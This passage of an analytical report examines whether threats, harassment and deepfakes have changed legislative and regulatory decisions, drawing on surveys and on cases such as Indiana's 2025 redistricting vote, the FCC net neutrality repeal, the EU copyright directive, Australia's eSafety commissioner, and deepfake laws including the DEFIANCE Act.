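The least visible way a threat can stop a bill is by discouraging a legislator from sponsoring it. Representative Cassidy of Illinois told Ramachandran and colleagues that she had decided not to lead bills on gun regulation because her children were too young and the threats "too common and too on point". Her decision could kill a bill if no one else would lead it, but would matter much less if a colleague did. Either way, the official record would not show that a threat had played any part.

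In surveys by Ramachandran and colleagues, about 20 per cent of state legislators and 40 per cent of local officeholders said that abuse had made them less willing to work on controversial topics. Women reported this more often than men, as they did for most of the other activities the surveys covered.

| Less willing because of abuse to | State legislators: men | State legislators: women | Local officeholders: men | Local officeholders: women |
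|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work on controversial topics | 16% | 31% | 34% | 48% |
| Post on social media | 43% | 52% | 46% | 65% |
| Hold public events (state) or take part in them (local) | 18% | 33% | 28% | 45% |

Fifty-three per cent of state legislators believed that abuse had deterred colleagues from controversial topics. The share who were deterred could be smaller, because many respondents could have had the same few colleagues in mind. For example, if one legislator in five is deterred, someone who knows ten colleagues well has about an 89 per cent chance of knowing at least one who is.

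None of these answers shows that a law changed. An official who is "less willing" to work on gun control may still sponsor a gun bill, or may avoid the subject in speeches but vote as before. Officials may blame abuse for a decision they made partly because the bill was unpopular. The surveys' low response rates may also make the percentages too high.

Officials can become more reluctant to take part in public life even when abuse does not increase. Local officials surveyed by the Bridging Divides Initiative reported about as much hostility in the third quarter of 2025 as in the previous quarter, but for most of the political and civic activities in the survey, more of them said hostility had made them less willing to take part. Months of abuse may have worn them down, or Charlie Kirk's killing that quarter may have made earlier threats more believable. Either effect would increase p in the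 model even if no one sent more messages. The published summary gives no percentages, so the increase in reluctance could be small.

*Silenced Voices* (Håkansson and Josefsson, 2026) examines politicians in Sweden who stay out of policy debates and concludes that violence marginalises women and immigrant politicians in those debates. Sweden has long had about as many women as men in politics, so counting seats would miss this effect. One of the researchers told Uppsala University that women also need the same opportunity as men to put issues on the agenda (Gunnarsson, 2026, *Fear silences women politicians in public debate*). A legislature could keep the same members and party balance but discuss different subjects.

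### Less time and fewer public meetings

Abuse takes up time that an office could spend on legislation. One legislator told Ramachandran and colleagues that staff had to get private phone numbers, repair damage on social media and report hundreds of hostile posts and comments. At two minutes each, 300 reports would take ten hours. A large office could spare that time, but a legislator with one aide might miss the deadline for an amendment. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens.

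Officials also reduce their contact with the public. Twenty-three per cent of state legislators said abuse had made them less likely to hold events in public spaces, and 46 per cent said they were less willing to post on social media. Some told Ramachandran and colleagues that they now post only occasional press releases and do not reply to anyone.

When harassment limits public meetings, the people who lose access to legislators are mostly those with no other way to meet them. A company with a lobbyist can still arrange a private meeting, but a tenant or a teacher who would have spoken at a town meeting may have to send an email. That email becomes easier to dismiss as machine-written letters become harder to recognise. Kreps and Kriner recommended more frequent town meetings as one protection against fake mail, but harassment makes them harder to hold.

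If harassment keeps a meeting from taking place, the resulting law could be worse even if the vote count stays the same. For example, the drafters might never hear about an unintended cost to small businesses. This effect would be hard to prove, because nobody can know what would have come up at the meeting.

### Leaving office or never running

The most extreme example in *Plata o Plomo?* comes from Colombia. In June 2002 the FARC, an armed guerrilla group, demanded that 463 mayors resign and threatened to kidnap or kill them. Within two months it had killed two mayors, and 222 of the 463 had resigned. The threats were very credible and made a specific demand, so they show what intimidation can do at its worst, but they are little guide to the likely effect of abusive emails in a country where police can protect most officials.

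American officials describe a milder version of the same pressure. Thirty-nine per cent of local officeholders told Ramachandran and colleagues that abuse had reduced their desire to run for re-election. The share was 48 per cent among women and 34 per cent among men. Among state legislators, 12 per cent said they were less keen to seek higher office. Some of these people will have run anyway, and others would have left even without the abuse, for family reasons or because they expected to lose.

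Better evidence on what officials did comes from Italy. *Attacking Women or their Policies?*, by Daniele, Dipoppa and Pulejo, uses fourteen years of data on attacks against mayors to compare women who narrowly won with similar men in comparable towns. In very close elections, the winner's gender is partly a matter of luck, so other differences between the towns should mostly even out. Attackers were about three times as likely to target the women.

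The researchers add in a VoxEU article that women mayors were generally as likely as men to seek re-election, but women who had been attacked were significantly less likely to. Comparing close elections supports a causal claim about who gets attacked, but it does not by itself prove that the attacks caused women to leave, because attacked mayors may also have had weaker local support or harder towns to govern.

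The researchers also found that attackers targeted women regardless of the women's policies, and that attacks were concentrated in towns where a woman mayor could still run again. This fits an effort to drive women out of office better than an effort to win a particular decision. Dal Bó and colleagues also allow for this motive, since a group may punish an official in the hope of getting a friendlier successor. Whether policy changes depends on the replacement. If a party replaces a departing mayor with someone who has the same programme, the town loses an experienced politician but may keep the same policies.

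### Why narrow majorities are fragile

Suppose a 15-member committee needs eight votes to pass a bill and nine members support it. After a series of threats, each supporter independently drops out, by staying away or voting no, with probability 0.2. The bill passes only if no more than one supporter drops out. The chance that nobody does is 0.8⁹, or 0.134, and the chance that exactly one does is 9 × 0.2 × 0.8⁸, or 0.302. The bill therefore has a 0.44 chance of passing, even though on average fewer than two supporters drop out.

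| Supporters | Chance that each drops out | How they decide | Chance that the bill passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.05 | Independently | 0.93 |
| 9 | 0.2 | Independently | 0.44 |
| 12 | 0.2 | Independently | 0.93 |
| 9 | 0.2 | All together | 0.80 |
| 12 | 0.2 | All together | 0.80 |

With 12 supporters, the bill can lose four votes and still pass, so the same threats do much less damage. A harasser therefore gains most when the vote is close, and a sponsor can protect a bill by winning a few more supporters than it needs.

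But real legislators do not decide independently. They hear about threats to one another, follow the same news and often take their lead from the same party leaders. In the last two rows of the table, either all the supporters drop out, with probability 0.2, or none do. This makes the narrow majority safer than it was with independent decisions, and the broad one less safe. A sponsor with 12 supporters may be overconfident if all 12 would follow the same nervous leader.

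The example also gives each supporter the same chance of dropping out. Someone who knows the likely count could target the two most vulnerable supporters. If each of those two dropped out with probability 0.7 and the other seven never did, the bill would fail almost half the time.

Dal Bó (2007), in *Bribing Voters*, showed that an outsider can also sway a committee at no cost by rewarding decisive votes differently from the rest. For example, the outsider could promise every member a token sum for voting as asked and a large sum if that vote is decisive. Each member then does better by accepting, whatever the others do. But if everyone accepts, no single vote is decisive, so the outsider never has to pay the large sum. Threats could work similarly. If harassers threaten to target whoever casts the deciding vote for a bill, its supporters may all abandon it, and the harassers would not have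 to carry out the threat.

### When threats backfire

Threats can also gain votes for the side they are meant to hurt. In the committee example, suppose each of the six opponents has a 0.1 probability of switching sides out of anger at the threats. If each of the nine original supporters still drops out with probability 0.2, the bill's chance of passing is 0.60, compared with 0.44 if no opponents switch.

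The model by Dal Bó and colleagues can account for this if a threat also raises c, the cost of giving in. A legislator who changes position after a widely reported bomb threat may look like a coward or feel responsible for encouraging the next one. Suppose the cost of giving in was 10 and the threatened punishment is 4. A bribe of 6 would have been enough, but if publicity raises the cost to 16, the group now has to offer 12. It would have done better to make no threat and offer 10. A secret threat is less likely to backfire, because nobody else will know why the legislator changed position.

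Some officials have gained sympathy after being harassed. A legislator of colour told Ramachandran and colleagues that a group of older, mostly right-leaning white residents became protective of her because her opponent's supporters had called her a terrorist. Current and former officials publicly supported Liz Ortega, a member of the California Assembly, after someone spread her home address. Ortega said that other women who had experienced threats had, if anything, become more determined.

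Such accounts probably make resistance look more common than it is, because officials who quietly dropped a bill have much less reason to give an interview than those who stood firm.

### Indiana's redistricting vote

States normally redraw their congressional districts once a decade, after the census. In 2025 Trump pressed Indiana to do so early to help Republicans keep control of the US House of Representatives. Republicans held 40 of the 50 seats in the state senate, but their leaders said in mid-November that the plan did not have enough support for a vote. Trump attacked the senators on social media, and threats began shortly afterwards, according to *Republican lawmakers in Indiana face ‘a very dangerous and intimidating process’* (Beaumont and Volmert, 2025).

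Someone made a false emergency report about the home of Senator Spencer Deery, an early opponent of the plan, while children were waiting for the school bus. The local police knew he might be a target and did not rush in. Another person emailed the police a pipe bomb scare involving Senator Jean Leising. By the day of the vote, at least a dozen legislators had said publicly that they had been targets of attempted swatting, bomb threats or similar acts.

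On 11 December the senate rejected the plan by 31 votes to 19. *Senate Republicans reject Trump’s plea for gerrymandered maps* (Davies and Smith, 2025) lists the 21 Republicans who joined all ten Democrats in voting no. If the threats were meant to win a majority for the plan, they failed.

Two of the 21 senators had not declared a position while the threats were under way, so their votes are more informative than those of senators who had opposed the plan for months. Linda Rogers had reported threats at her home and her family's golf course, and Greg Goode had been a target of swatting. Goode said his constituents' overwhelming opposition had influenced him. If fear had decided either vote, it would probably have been a yes, assuming the people behind the threats wanted the plan to pass.

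That assumption may be wrong. The police had not disclosed a motive, and Good Morning America reported that the targets included Governor Mike Braun, who supported the plan. There was also a pipe bomb scare at the business of Andy Zay, a senator who supported the plan but had criticised Trump's pressure on legislators. Like Thomasz Szabo's swatting group, some of the people responsible may have had no policy aim.

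Several senators said the pressure had backfired. Leising traced her decision to the day her grandson's basketball team received hostile texts about her (Bradner, *The deeply personal reasons why many Indiana Senate Republicans said no*). Greg Walker, another target of attempted swatting, felt that a yes vote would reward wrongdoing. Sue Glick told Davies and Smith that when people in Indiana are bullied, "we dig in our heels".

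But the threats alone probably did not defeat the plan. It needed 26 votes and got 19, so the threats would have had to move at least seven of the 21 Republicans from yes to no. Glick already opposed the plan on other grounds, and the texts that angered Leising were hostile but apparently not threatening. Mike Bohacek said he voted no in response to Trump's language, but he meant an insulting word for people with disabilities, which offended him because his daughter has Down syndrome. Other senators told Fortune (2025) that they had leaned against the plan from the start because their constituents disliked it. The leaders' count in mid-November also suggests that the threats alone did not defeat the plan.

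The threats may have affected when the senate voted. Mirror Indy (2025) reported that the senate's leader, Rodric Bray, had refused to call members back for a vote but changed his mind after several of them received threats. Bray said the issue was "causing a lot of strife" and that the senate would settle it. The White House had also been demanding a vote, so the threats were not the only possible reason. The senate rejected the plan, and under its rules that kept the plan off the agenda until 2027.

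Lawful pressure had a clearer effect. Trump's allies spent at least $8.3 million on the May 2026 senate primaries (PBS). Six Republicans who had voted against redistricting lost, while Goode won (Ballotpedia, *Record high number of Republican senators lose Indiana primaries*, 2026). Deery won by three votes after the state supreme court overruled a recount commission that had declared his opponent the winner (Indiana Capital Chronicle). In July Bray announced he would step down as leader (Associated Press, *Republican Indiana Senate leader who defied Trump on redistricting leaving post*, 2026).

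The primaries will complicate any later test in Indiana. If a redistricting bill returns in 2027 and a senator who voted no in 2025 votes yes, the reason could just as easily be fear of losing the next primary as fear of another bomb threat.

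## What happened when officials were attacked over rules for online platforms?

Officials were threatened over internet rules in four well-documented cases, and the threats did not clearly decide the outcome in any of them. American regulators repealed net neutrality and the European Parliament adopted a copyright directive despite the threats. A US disinformation board collapsed within three weeks and an Australian regulator dropped a court case, but both efforts had other problems that could have led to the same result. The board's director and the Australian regulator have both reported being targets of deepfakes, although the director discovered hers only after she resigned.

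### The net neutrality repeal, 2017

In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites and from charging companies for faster delivery. In 2017 Ajit Pai, the FCC's chairman under President Trump, proposed repealing these "net neutrality" rules. The FCC received more than 22 million comments, a record, and the New York attorney general's office later found that nearly 18 million were fake.

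Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, traces the fake comments to Broadband for America, an industry group whose members include AT&T and Comcast. The group spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million of them, or about 50 cents each. The campaign also sent half a million fake letters to Congress. According to internal documents, the aim was to give Pai "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. The companies hired for the work reused names and addresses they already held, and one copied details stolen in a data breach.

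On the side favouring net neutrality, a 19-year-old Californian submitted more than 7.7 million fake comments, and investigators could not trace the source of another 1.6 million. The fake comments were split almost evenly, with slightly more supporting net neutrality, the side that lost.

On 14 December 2017, just before the FCC voted on repealing net neutrality rules, a caller told the agency that two bombs in the building would go off in 30 minutes, according to The Hill's *FCC hearing room evacuated ahead of net neutrality vote*. Officers cleared the hearing room and searched it with dogs. The commissioners then voted three to two for repeal, a result The Washington Times (2017) called "widely expected".

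Five days later Markara Man, a 33-year-old Californian, began sending Pai emails. One listed three places in or around Arlington, Virginia, and threatened to kill members of Pai's family (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Virginia, *Man Sentenced for Threatening to Murder Family of FCC Chairman*). The Justice Department said Man was trying to make Pai reverse his position, and a judge sentenced Man to 20 months in prison (Media Confidential, *Man Gets Prison Time For Threatening FCC's Pai*, 2019). The commission had already voted when Man sent the emails, so the threat could have worked only if Pai had reopened the issue.

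The industry's comment campaign was organised, although the attorney general's office found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud". Prosecutors described Man's emails as the work of one person, and the bomb caller was unidentified. None of this required generative AI, and the fake comments took only lists of names and a way to submit them in bulk.

The simplest explanation for the repeal is the party balance on the commission. Reuters' *Federal Communications Commission Repeals Net Neutrality Rules* (2017) reports that the commissioners voted along party lines on the chairman's proposal. The day before, 18 state attorneys general had asked the FCC to wait for investigations into the fake comments (Pennsylvania Attorney General's *18 Attorneys General Cite Huge Amount of Fake Comments*), but the commission went ahead. The comments may have made the decision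 easier to defend, as the industry intended, but they probably did not change any commissioner's vote.

The penalties came much later, when three of the companies that had supplied fake comments agreed to pay $4.4 million in 2021 and three more agreed to pay $615,000 in 2023, according to Insurance Journal (2023). The total is slightly more than the industry group had spent on the campaign.

### The EU copyright directive, 2018–2019

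The most disputed part of the directive was Article 13, which became Article 17 in the final text. It would require platforms to either get licences for copyrighted material their users uploaded or keep it off their services. Opponents said this would force platforms to install upload filters, which could also block lawful posts. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, was responsible for steering the bill through the European Parliament as its rapporteur.

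In June 2018 Voss and other supporters emailed fellow members to complain that opponents were flooding their inboxes. The email, described in CREATe's *MEP’s email claims that Copyright Directive criticisms are “factually incorrect”* (2018), warned against giving in to "spam campaigns and misinformation funded by the US tech giants". In S&D Group's *Lobbying over copyright reform crossed a line*, the leader of the Parliament's centre-left group said that numerous members had received serious threats in the days before a vote. He told lobby groups on both sides that their actions had consequences.

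The clearest attempt at coercion came in March 2019, when a post on a Finnish forum claimed that a bomb in Voss's Bonn office would go off if the Parliament approved the directive the following week, according to RightsTech's *EU copyright debate turns sinister as MEP receives bomb threat* (2019). Unlike most abuse, this threat depended on a future decision, but Voss was only one of hundreds of members voting and could not have decided the result alone. Julia Reda, a leading opponent of the directive, condemned threats against politicians (FileHippo's *Copyright MEP in bomb threat scare*).

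The mass mail was at least partly organised, but the two sides disagreed about who was behind it. *Did Google Astroturf Group Fail to Report Copyright Lobbying to Canadian Authorities?*, a post on The Trichordist, a blog that campaigns for musicians, accuses the Canadian group OpenMedia of swamping members with template messages, automated calls and faxes. The website leistungsschutzrecht.info, which is critical of the reform, objects that politicians dismissed worried citizens as bots or paid supporters of Google. Template emails, like those sent through Fight Chat Control, are lawful when people choose to send them, even if a company would benefit. None of these accounts connects the email campaigns to the bomb threat or mentions synthetic media.

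On 26 March 2019 the Parliament adopted the directive with 348 votes in favour (EUbusiness' *Censorship machine takes over EU's internet* (2019)). Opponents had come much closer in an earlier vote on whether to consider amendments. They were five votes short, and ten members later said they had voted the wrong way by accident, according to the software company Boxcryptor. Those ten votes could have reversed the result, so the mistakes may have affected the law more than the bomb threat did, although the Parliament might still have rejected the amendments.

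Volker Rieck, a supporter of the directive, argues in *Anatomy of a political hack* that intimidation worked in an earlier vote, in summer 2018. He writes that many members stayed away, "possibly because they took the death threats seriously", and that others switched sides because they mistook the campaign for genuine protest. But members miss votes for many reasons, and some who switched may have been persuaded that filters were a bad idea. The Trichordist, which also supported the directive, writes that the email campaign backfired, although it may mean a different vote. Even if Rieck is right, the campaign only delayed the directive.

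### The Disinformation Governance Board, 2022

In spring 2022 the US Department of Homeland Security announced a board to coordinate its agencies' work on disinformation. For example, if a foreign government released a deepfake with false instructions for escaping a disaster, the board would have helped the emergency agency get accurate information to the public. The board had no power to make platforms remove anything. Many critics still feared that it would police online speech, and some called it the "Ministry of Truth", after the propaganda ministry in George Orwell's novel *1984*.

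Much of the hostility targeted the board's director, Nina Jankowicz, who later founded the American Sunlight Project. Merchant and Seitz (2022) report in *New ‘disinformation’ board paused amid free-speech questions* that she received rape and death threats by phone, email and Twitter, and that some people urged her to kill herself. People also doxxed her and her family. Two weeks before her baby was due, she said in NPR's *She joined DHS to fight disinformation* that she had reported death threats on all but at most three days in three weeks.

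The Washington Post attributed the board's fall to "coordinated online attacks", a description that Reason's *Nina Jankowicz's Faulty Record, Not Her Critics, Doomed the Disinformation Board* quotes critically. But the Post described something closer to networked harassment. Influencers singled out Jankowicz and repeated misleading claims about her, and followers joined in. Jankowicz said that people who spread caricatures of her encouraged the abuse "whether or not they say those words themselves". Accounts of those three weeks do not mention synthetic media. She discovered sexual deepfakes of herself the following year.

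On 18 May, three weeks after the announcement, the department paused the board for a 75-day review, and Jankowicz resigned. The department also suspended internal working groups on false and misleading information. One veteran official told the Post that this response was "mind-boggling".

The rival explanation is that the department designed and launched the board badly. Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas struggled to explain its purpose and funding to Congress. Twenty Republican state attorneys general threatened legal action, and Senator Mitt Romney called it a "terrible idea". Reason argues that Jankowicz was also a poor choice, because she had treated a story about the laptop of President Biden's son Hunter as probable Russian disinformation. Jankowicz defended her record but agreed that the department had left an "information vacuum" and that the board's name sounded scary.

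Opposition from politicians and the threatened lawsuits were probably enough to explain the pause. Two officials told Merchant and Seitz that Mayorkas had acted because of the negative reaction and because the controversy was hindering the department's other work on disinformation. Neither official mentioned Jankowicz's safety. The reaction included false claims and personal abuse as well as fair criticism. The abuse may have added to the pressure, but no one has shown that the board would have survived without it.

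The threats are more likely to have influenced Jankowicz's decision to resign. She called them the worst part of the experience and said she did not want the "rancor" to overshadow the birth of her child. But she also doubted that the department was up to the task and was unsure whether the board had a future. Reason reports that she first decided to resign, reconsidered when told the pause might be temporary, and then left anyway. This suggests her decision depended partly on the board's prospects.

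### Australia's eSafety Commissioner, 2024

Julie Inman Grant was enforcing an existing law, not proposing a new one. On 15 April 2024 an attacker stabbed a bishop during a livestreamed church service in Sydney, and she told Meta and X to remove footage of the attack. Meta complied within an hour. X blocked the footage in Australia but left it up elsewhere, so her office obtained a temporary court order against X.

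Elon Musk began posting about her on 22 April. The next day, X users mentioned her or her office 73,694 times, compared with a daily average of 145 between April and December 2023, according to *It's Everyone's Problem* (Jankowicz, Gomez-O'Keefe and colleagues, 2024). Mentions still averaged 2,585 a day between May and mid-June. Jankowicz, the lead author, is the former director of the disinformation board.

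These figures include all mentions, whether abusive or not. To estimate the abusive share, the researchers took 1,054 posts from 22 and 23 April that contained Inman Grant's name or X handle. A language model classed 70 per cent as negative. The researchers then searched the remaining posts for slurs and for terms linked to conspiracy theories about her, which raised the negative share to 83 per cent. They do not describe a similar check for posts wrongly classed as negative, so the correction could only raise the share. Some of the negative posts may also have been ordinary criticism rather than abuse.

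The model classed 10 per cent of the posts as threatening, but not all were necessarily threats of physical harm. One, addressed to Inman Grant, read "you marxists will soon be wiped out", which is alarming but not clearly a threat to attack her. Even if only 1 per cent of the 73,694 mentions were threats, that would be more than 700 in a day. Outside X, neo-Nazi groups doxxed her, and Australian police advised her against travelling to the United States.

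Some reports from 2026 misdate this burst of abuse. Bannister's *Online safety leader stares down abuse, death threats* and SBS's *eSafety Commissioner says she's received death threats over social media ban* both place it after the government announced its ban on social media accounts for children under 16. But the government was still considering the ban in June 2024, two months after Musk's posts, according to BBC News' *The woman tasked with kicking Australian kids off social media* (2026). The ban took effect on 10 December 2025. Bannister and SBS also state that 80 per cent of 75,000 posts were "toxic, harmful and plausible death threats". That is close to the share Jankowicz and colleagues classed as negative, but about eight times the share they classed as threatening.

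Most of the abuse is best described as networked, because there is no public evidence that Musk or anyone else directed the people who sent it. Inman Grant called Musk's post a "dog whistle", meaning that he signalled to followers without instructing them. Local groups openly organised other pressure by urging people to swamp her office with freedom of information requests, which rose by more than 3,000 per cent. Such requests are lawful, but answering them takes staff time that could go to victims of online abuse.

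Inman Grant writes in *Deepfakes, doxxing, death threats* that she has experienced all three, but she does not say when the deepfakes appeared or what they showed. They may not have been part of the 2024 burst, and the analysis of X posts did not measure them.

On 5 June 2024 Inman Grant dropped the Federal Court case. She said she had weighed "multiple considerations", including other litigation, and would pursue the dispute in a tribunal instead (statement quoted in Johnson, 2024, *eSafety drops Federal Court action against X, Commissioner claims deaths threats made*). She described the threats in a television interview but did not give them as a reason for dropping the case. The government and the opposition leader both supported her publicly.

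A setback in court is a more likely explanation. The BBC reported that a judge had already found that removing the posts worldwide would not be "reasonable", because other countries would probably ignore or disparage such an order. The threats may also have influenced her, since they had forced her to involve the police and change her movements. But they did not make her avoid further disputes with X, as her office had five other cases against the company a few months later.

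Australia's rules for platforms then became stricter. The under-16 ban initially covered ten platforms, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. In April 2026 Inman Grant said of her abusers, "the more they target me, the more I dig in". Parliament passed the ban, and she had at first been sceptical of it, so it should not be credited to her defiance. In June 2024 she had compared the internet to the sea, which Australians do not fence off from children, and she told BBC News that she "had to come around" to the idea of a ban.

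Her office has also faced lawful challenges. In February 2026 the Full Federal Court ruled that the office had improperly issued a takedown notice over a post about a school club, according to Henderson, an opposition senator. Such a ruling can limit what regulators may do even if they are not intimidated. Jim Jordan, the Republican who chairs the US House Judiciary Committee, threatened her with contempt charges if she refused to testify about Australia's laws.

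Inman Grant was still in office in November 2026, when she called for stronger powers to examine how platforms and AI systems work (Telecompaper, *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*). She has also called for regulators to receive security like that provided to members of parliament. Her second term ends in January 2027. In February she said that it would probably be time to hand over, and that the job takes "a lot of resolve". Her leaving after ten years and two terms is not evidence that harassers forced her out. A new bill could turn the office into a committee (McConvey, 2026, *Australia could make eSafety a committee to handle enforcement*). Whatever the reason for that change, harassers would no longer have one obvious person to blame.

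### Why the known cases are a biased sample

| Case | Was it organised? | Synthetic media | Outcome | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net neutrality repeal | Industry's fake comments were; threats apparently not | None reported | Adopted | Party majority |
| EU copyright directive | Mass mail partly; source of threats unclear | None reported | Adopted | Majority support, with lobbying on both sides |
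| Disinformation Governance Board | Mostly networked | None reported at the time | Paused; director resigned | Vague mandate and poor launch |
| eSafety's case against X | Mostly networked | Deepfakes, date unknown | Case dropped; other cases continued | Judge's ruling on worldwide removal |

These cases are known because each involved a public dispute and a prominent official. Reporters could follow what happened to the measure, and the officials or their colleagues were willing to talk about the threats. When a legislator quietly abandons a bill after a threatening phone call, there may be no draft, vote or resignation to report, and colleagues may assume that the legislator lost interest. The public knows why Representative Cassidy of Illinois stopped leading gun bills only because she told researchers.

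Uneven reporting can make threats look much less effective than they are. Suppose 100 proposed laws attract threats, and the threats lead sponsors to quietly abandon 20 of them. If reporters learn of 40 of the 80 that go ahead but only one of the 20 that don't, threats will seem to have stopped one in 41 proposals, or about 2 per cent, when they actually stopped 20 per cent.

Police records would also miss many cases. According to City St George's, University of London, only 25 per cent of respondents to the UN Women survey of women in public life had reported online violence to the police, and 19 per cent said they censored themselves at work because of it. The respondents were not mainly legislators, so the percentages may differ for lawmakers.

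Known cases could exaggerate the effect of abuse on resignations while hiding its effect on bills that nobody introduced. Journalists have good reason to cover an official who resigns after death threats, but little reason to cover one who receives the same threats and carries on as usual. An official whose project has failed may also prefer blaming harassers to admitting that the project was badly planned.

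A better study would start from a list of proposals rather than news about threats. Researchers could take all the bills a legislature's drafting staff prepared in one session, including those never introduced, and ask the sponsors in confidence why they pursued or dropped each one. Even this would miss legislators who gave up before asking for a draft.

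## Has harassment changed decisions about AI?

Harassment has not clearly decided any of the best-documented disputes over AI. Two legislators, Jess Asato in Britain and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in the United States, have pressed for stronger laws on sexual deepfakes despite being targets themselves. Someone fired into the home of an Indianapolis councillor over an AI data centre, and a township treasurer in Michigan resigned because of death threats, but limits on data centres also have wide public support. In disputes over laws on advanced AI models, most of the documented pressure has come from campaign spending, lobbying and the White House.

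### Jess Asato's campaign and lawsuit

Asato is the Labour MP for Lowestoft, in eastern England. By January 2026 she had campaigned for more than a year and a half to ban nudification apps. That month, while Grok's users were flooding X with sexualised images, she publicly condemned the chatbot. Fake images of her then began to circulate. Quartz reported that they included pictures of her in a bikini and a video of her "being chloroformed and prepared for a sexual assault".

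In an interview published on 13 January, *Lowestoft MP says AI-generated images left her feeling “powerless”* (Oak, 2026), the MP said she had felt sick when she first saw the images. The woman in them "really looked like it was me", she said, and she was most upset that people might think the pictures were real. She believed that those responsible wanted to silence women, and that they tell women who object to such images that they shouldn't be in public life.

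Unlike Thomasz Szabo's hoax calls, the images were a form of pressure on lawmaking, because they followed something Asato had said as a legislator. No public evidence shows that the people who made the images acted together. The video was severe enough to count as harassment by itself, but it may not meet the definition of a threat because it depicted an assault without stating that anyone would carry one out.

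Asato kept speaking out after the abuse, telling Oak she would use the experience "to try to make our laws stronger" and urging the government to speed up a ban on nudification tools. She also wanted ministers to bring into force an offence of creating intimate images without consent. Creating or requesting such a deepfake of an adult has since become illegal in the UK. Parliament had approved the offence before Asato was abused, so the abuse cannot explain why it exists. The outcry over Grok may have hurried ministers, but Grok's users had targeted a great many other women too.

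In June Asato sued Grok's developer, xAI, in the High Court in London for misuse of private information and breaches of data protection law. She asked for damages, a ruling that the company had acted unlawfully and an order to make it stop. Prime Minister Keir Starmer publicly backed her. In July she asked the court to require "effective and permanent technical measures" against manipulated images of her, according to The Next Web's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*. She had some reason not to rely on the company's promises, since Reuters found in early February that Grok was still producing sexualised images of people, even when users warned that the subjects had not consented.

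The company, now called SpaceXSI, denied liability in a written defence dated 29 October. Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) reports that it had removed the images that broke its terms, including the chloroform video, but left others online. Its lawyers argue that reasonable people would see the remaining images as "AI-generated, fictitious and implausible", so Asato could not expect privacy in them. On data protection, the company says it did not decide what users typed. Asato replied that the company wants to "have it both ways". She says it admits rewriting users' requests to add graphic details and publishing the results from an account it controls.

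The company's privacy argument depends partly on how realistic the images are, and Asato's reaction to the bikini pictures suggests that at least some could fool people. The argument also assumes that a fake violates someone's privacy only if viewers might believe it, but a sexual fake can humiliate its target even if no one believes it. If the court accepts the argument, privacy law could be hardest to use against people who make the least believable images, although other laws might still apply.

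An order covering only images of Asato would protect one MP, but a finding that the company is liable for how it designed Grok would give it a reason to change the tool for everyone. The company says Asato is not entitled even to the narrower order. By 20 November the case had not gone beyond written arguments.

### The DEFIANCE Act

Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman from New York, told Rolling Stone in April 2024 about coming across a sexual deepfake of herself. Her first thought was "I need to get this off my screen". The next year she and Laurel Lee, a Republican from Florida, introduced the DEFIANCE Act in the House of Representatives.

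The DEFIANCE Act would let people depicted in sexual deepfakes sue those who knowingly make or share them without consent, or who keep them with intent to share them. Labelling an image as fake would not protect the person who made it. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026) lists damages of $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake is tied to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Victims would have ten years to sue and could ask to use a pseudonym, which would matter to an official who does not want a lawsuit to publicise the images.

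The Senate passed the bill on 13 January 2026 without objection. Mollenkamp, reporting for CQ Roll Call, linked the vote to the outcry over AI-generated images. The outcry can't be the whole explanation, because the Senate had also passed an earlier version unanimously. But if the abuse affected the Senate at all, it probably helped the bill.

The bill stalled in the House. At a news conference on 22 January, its sponsors reported progress in talks with House leaders, and a statement from Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office described the coalition behind the bill as growing. Nearly 60 House members from both parties had co-sponsored it by July. But the House had not voted by 2 December, two weeks after the media personality Paris Hilton returned to the Capitol to lobby for the bill. CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026) quotes her as saying, "The laws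 aren't protecting us."

The best-supported explanation for why the bill has not become law is party politics. In July Politico reported that four people working closely on the bill accused Republican leaders of blocking it to deny Ocasio-Cortez a victory before a possible run for president in 2028. One said the leaders were "unwilling to give AOC a win", according to Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026). Ocasio-Cortez gave the same explanation in an interview a week later (DeFrank, 2026, *AOC Says Bipartisan Bill Against Sexual Predators Is Frozen in Congress*).

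The four people were anonymous and presumably wanted the bill to pass, so they had a reason to blame the leadership. Other outlets on the left and right repeated the story, but they relied on Politico and add little independent support. The explanation is more convincing because Republican leaders gave no other. Jim Jordan, who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, called the bill "very important" but had not planned any committee action. Speaker Mike Johnson said he supported it but was unsure of its status in committee, according to Wheeler in *Republicans Love This AOC-Led Bill, But They Don’t Want To Pass It*. Lee, the bill's lead Republican, said she had "growing concern" about the delay. Congress had also already passed a law against publishing such images, which Melania Trump championed, so Republicans do not seem to object to the subject.

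Other explanations are possible. Senator Cynthia Lummis argued in 2024 that an earlier version was too broad and could expose platforms to many lawsuits even if they tried in good faith to remove deepfakes. The House also had a crowded calendar. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported in June that Congress was running out of chances to pass major bills on AI and children's safety, partly because negotiators were trying to combine them with limits on state AI laws. Industry opposition seems a less likely reason, since OpenAI has urged the House to pass the bill.

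None of these accounts suggests that anyone threatened House leaders over the bill. The deepfakes of Ocasio-Cortez did not stop her from sponsoring it, and her prominence may have hurt its chances more than the abuse did.

The November 2026 midterm elections will allow a partial test of the explanation based on party rivalry. Democrats won the House, so Jordan will lose the committee chair in January 2027, and the present bill will expire when the new Congress begins. If the House quickly passes a new version, that explanation will look stronger, but it won't be proved, because Democrats may simply care more about the bill.

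### Attacks on local officials over data centres

National or state legislatures usually pass AI laws, but a company often needs permission from a town or county to build a data centre. Most of the reported threats over these decisions come from people who want less AI infrastructure.

At about 12:45 a.m. on 6 April 2026, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city-county councillor, and left a note that read "No Data Centers". Gibson and his eight-year-old son were unhurt, but bullets struck a few steps from the table where the boy had played the day before. The previous week, a city commission had approved the rezoning of land in Gibson's district for a $500 million data centre.

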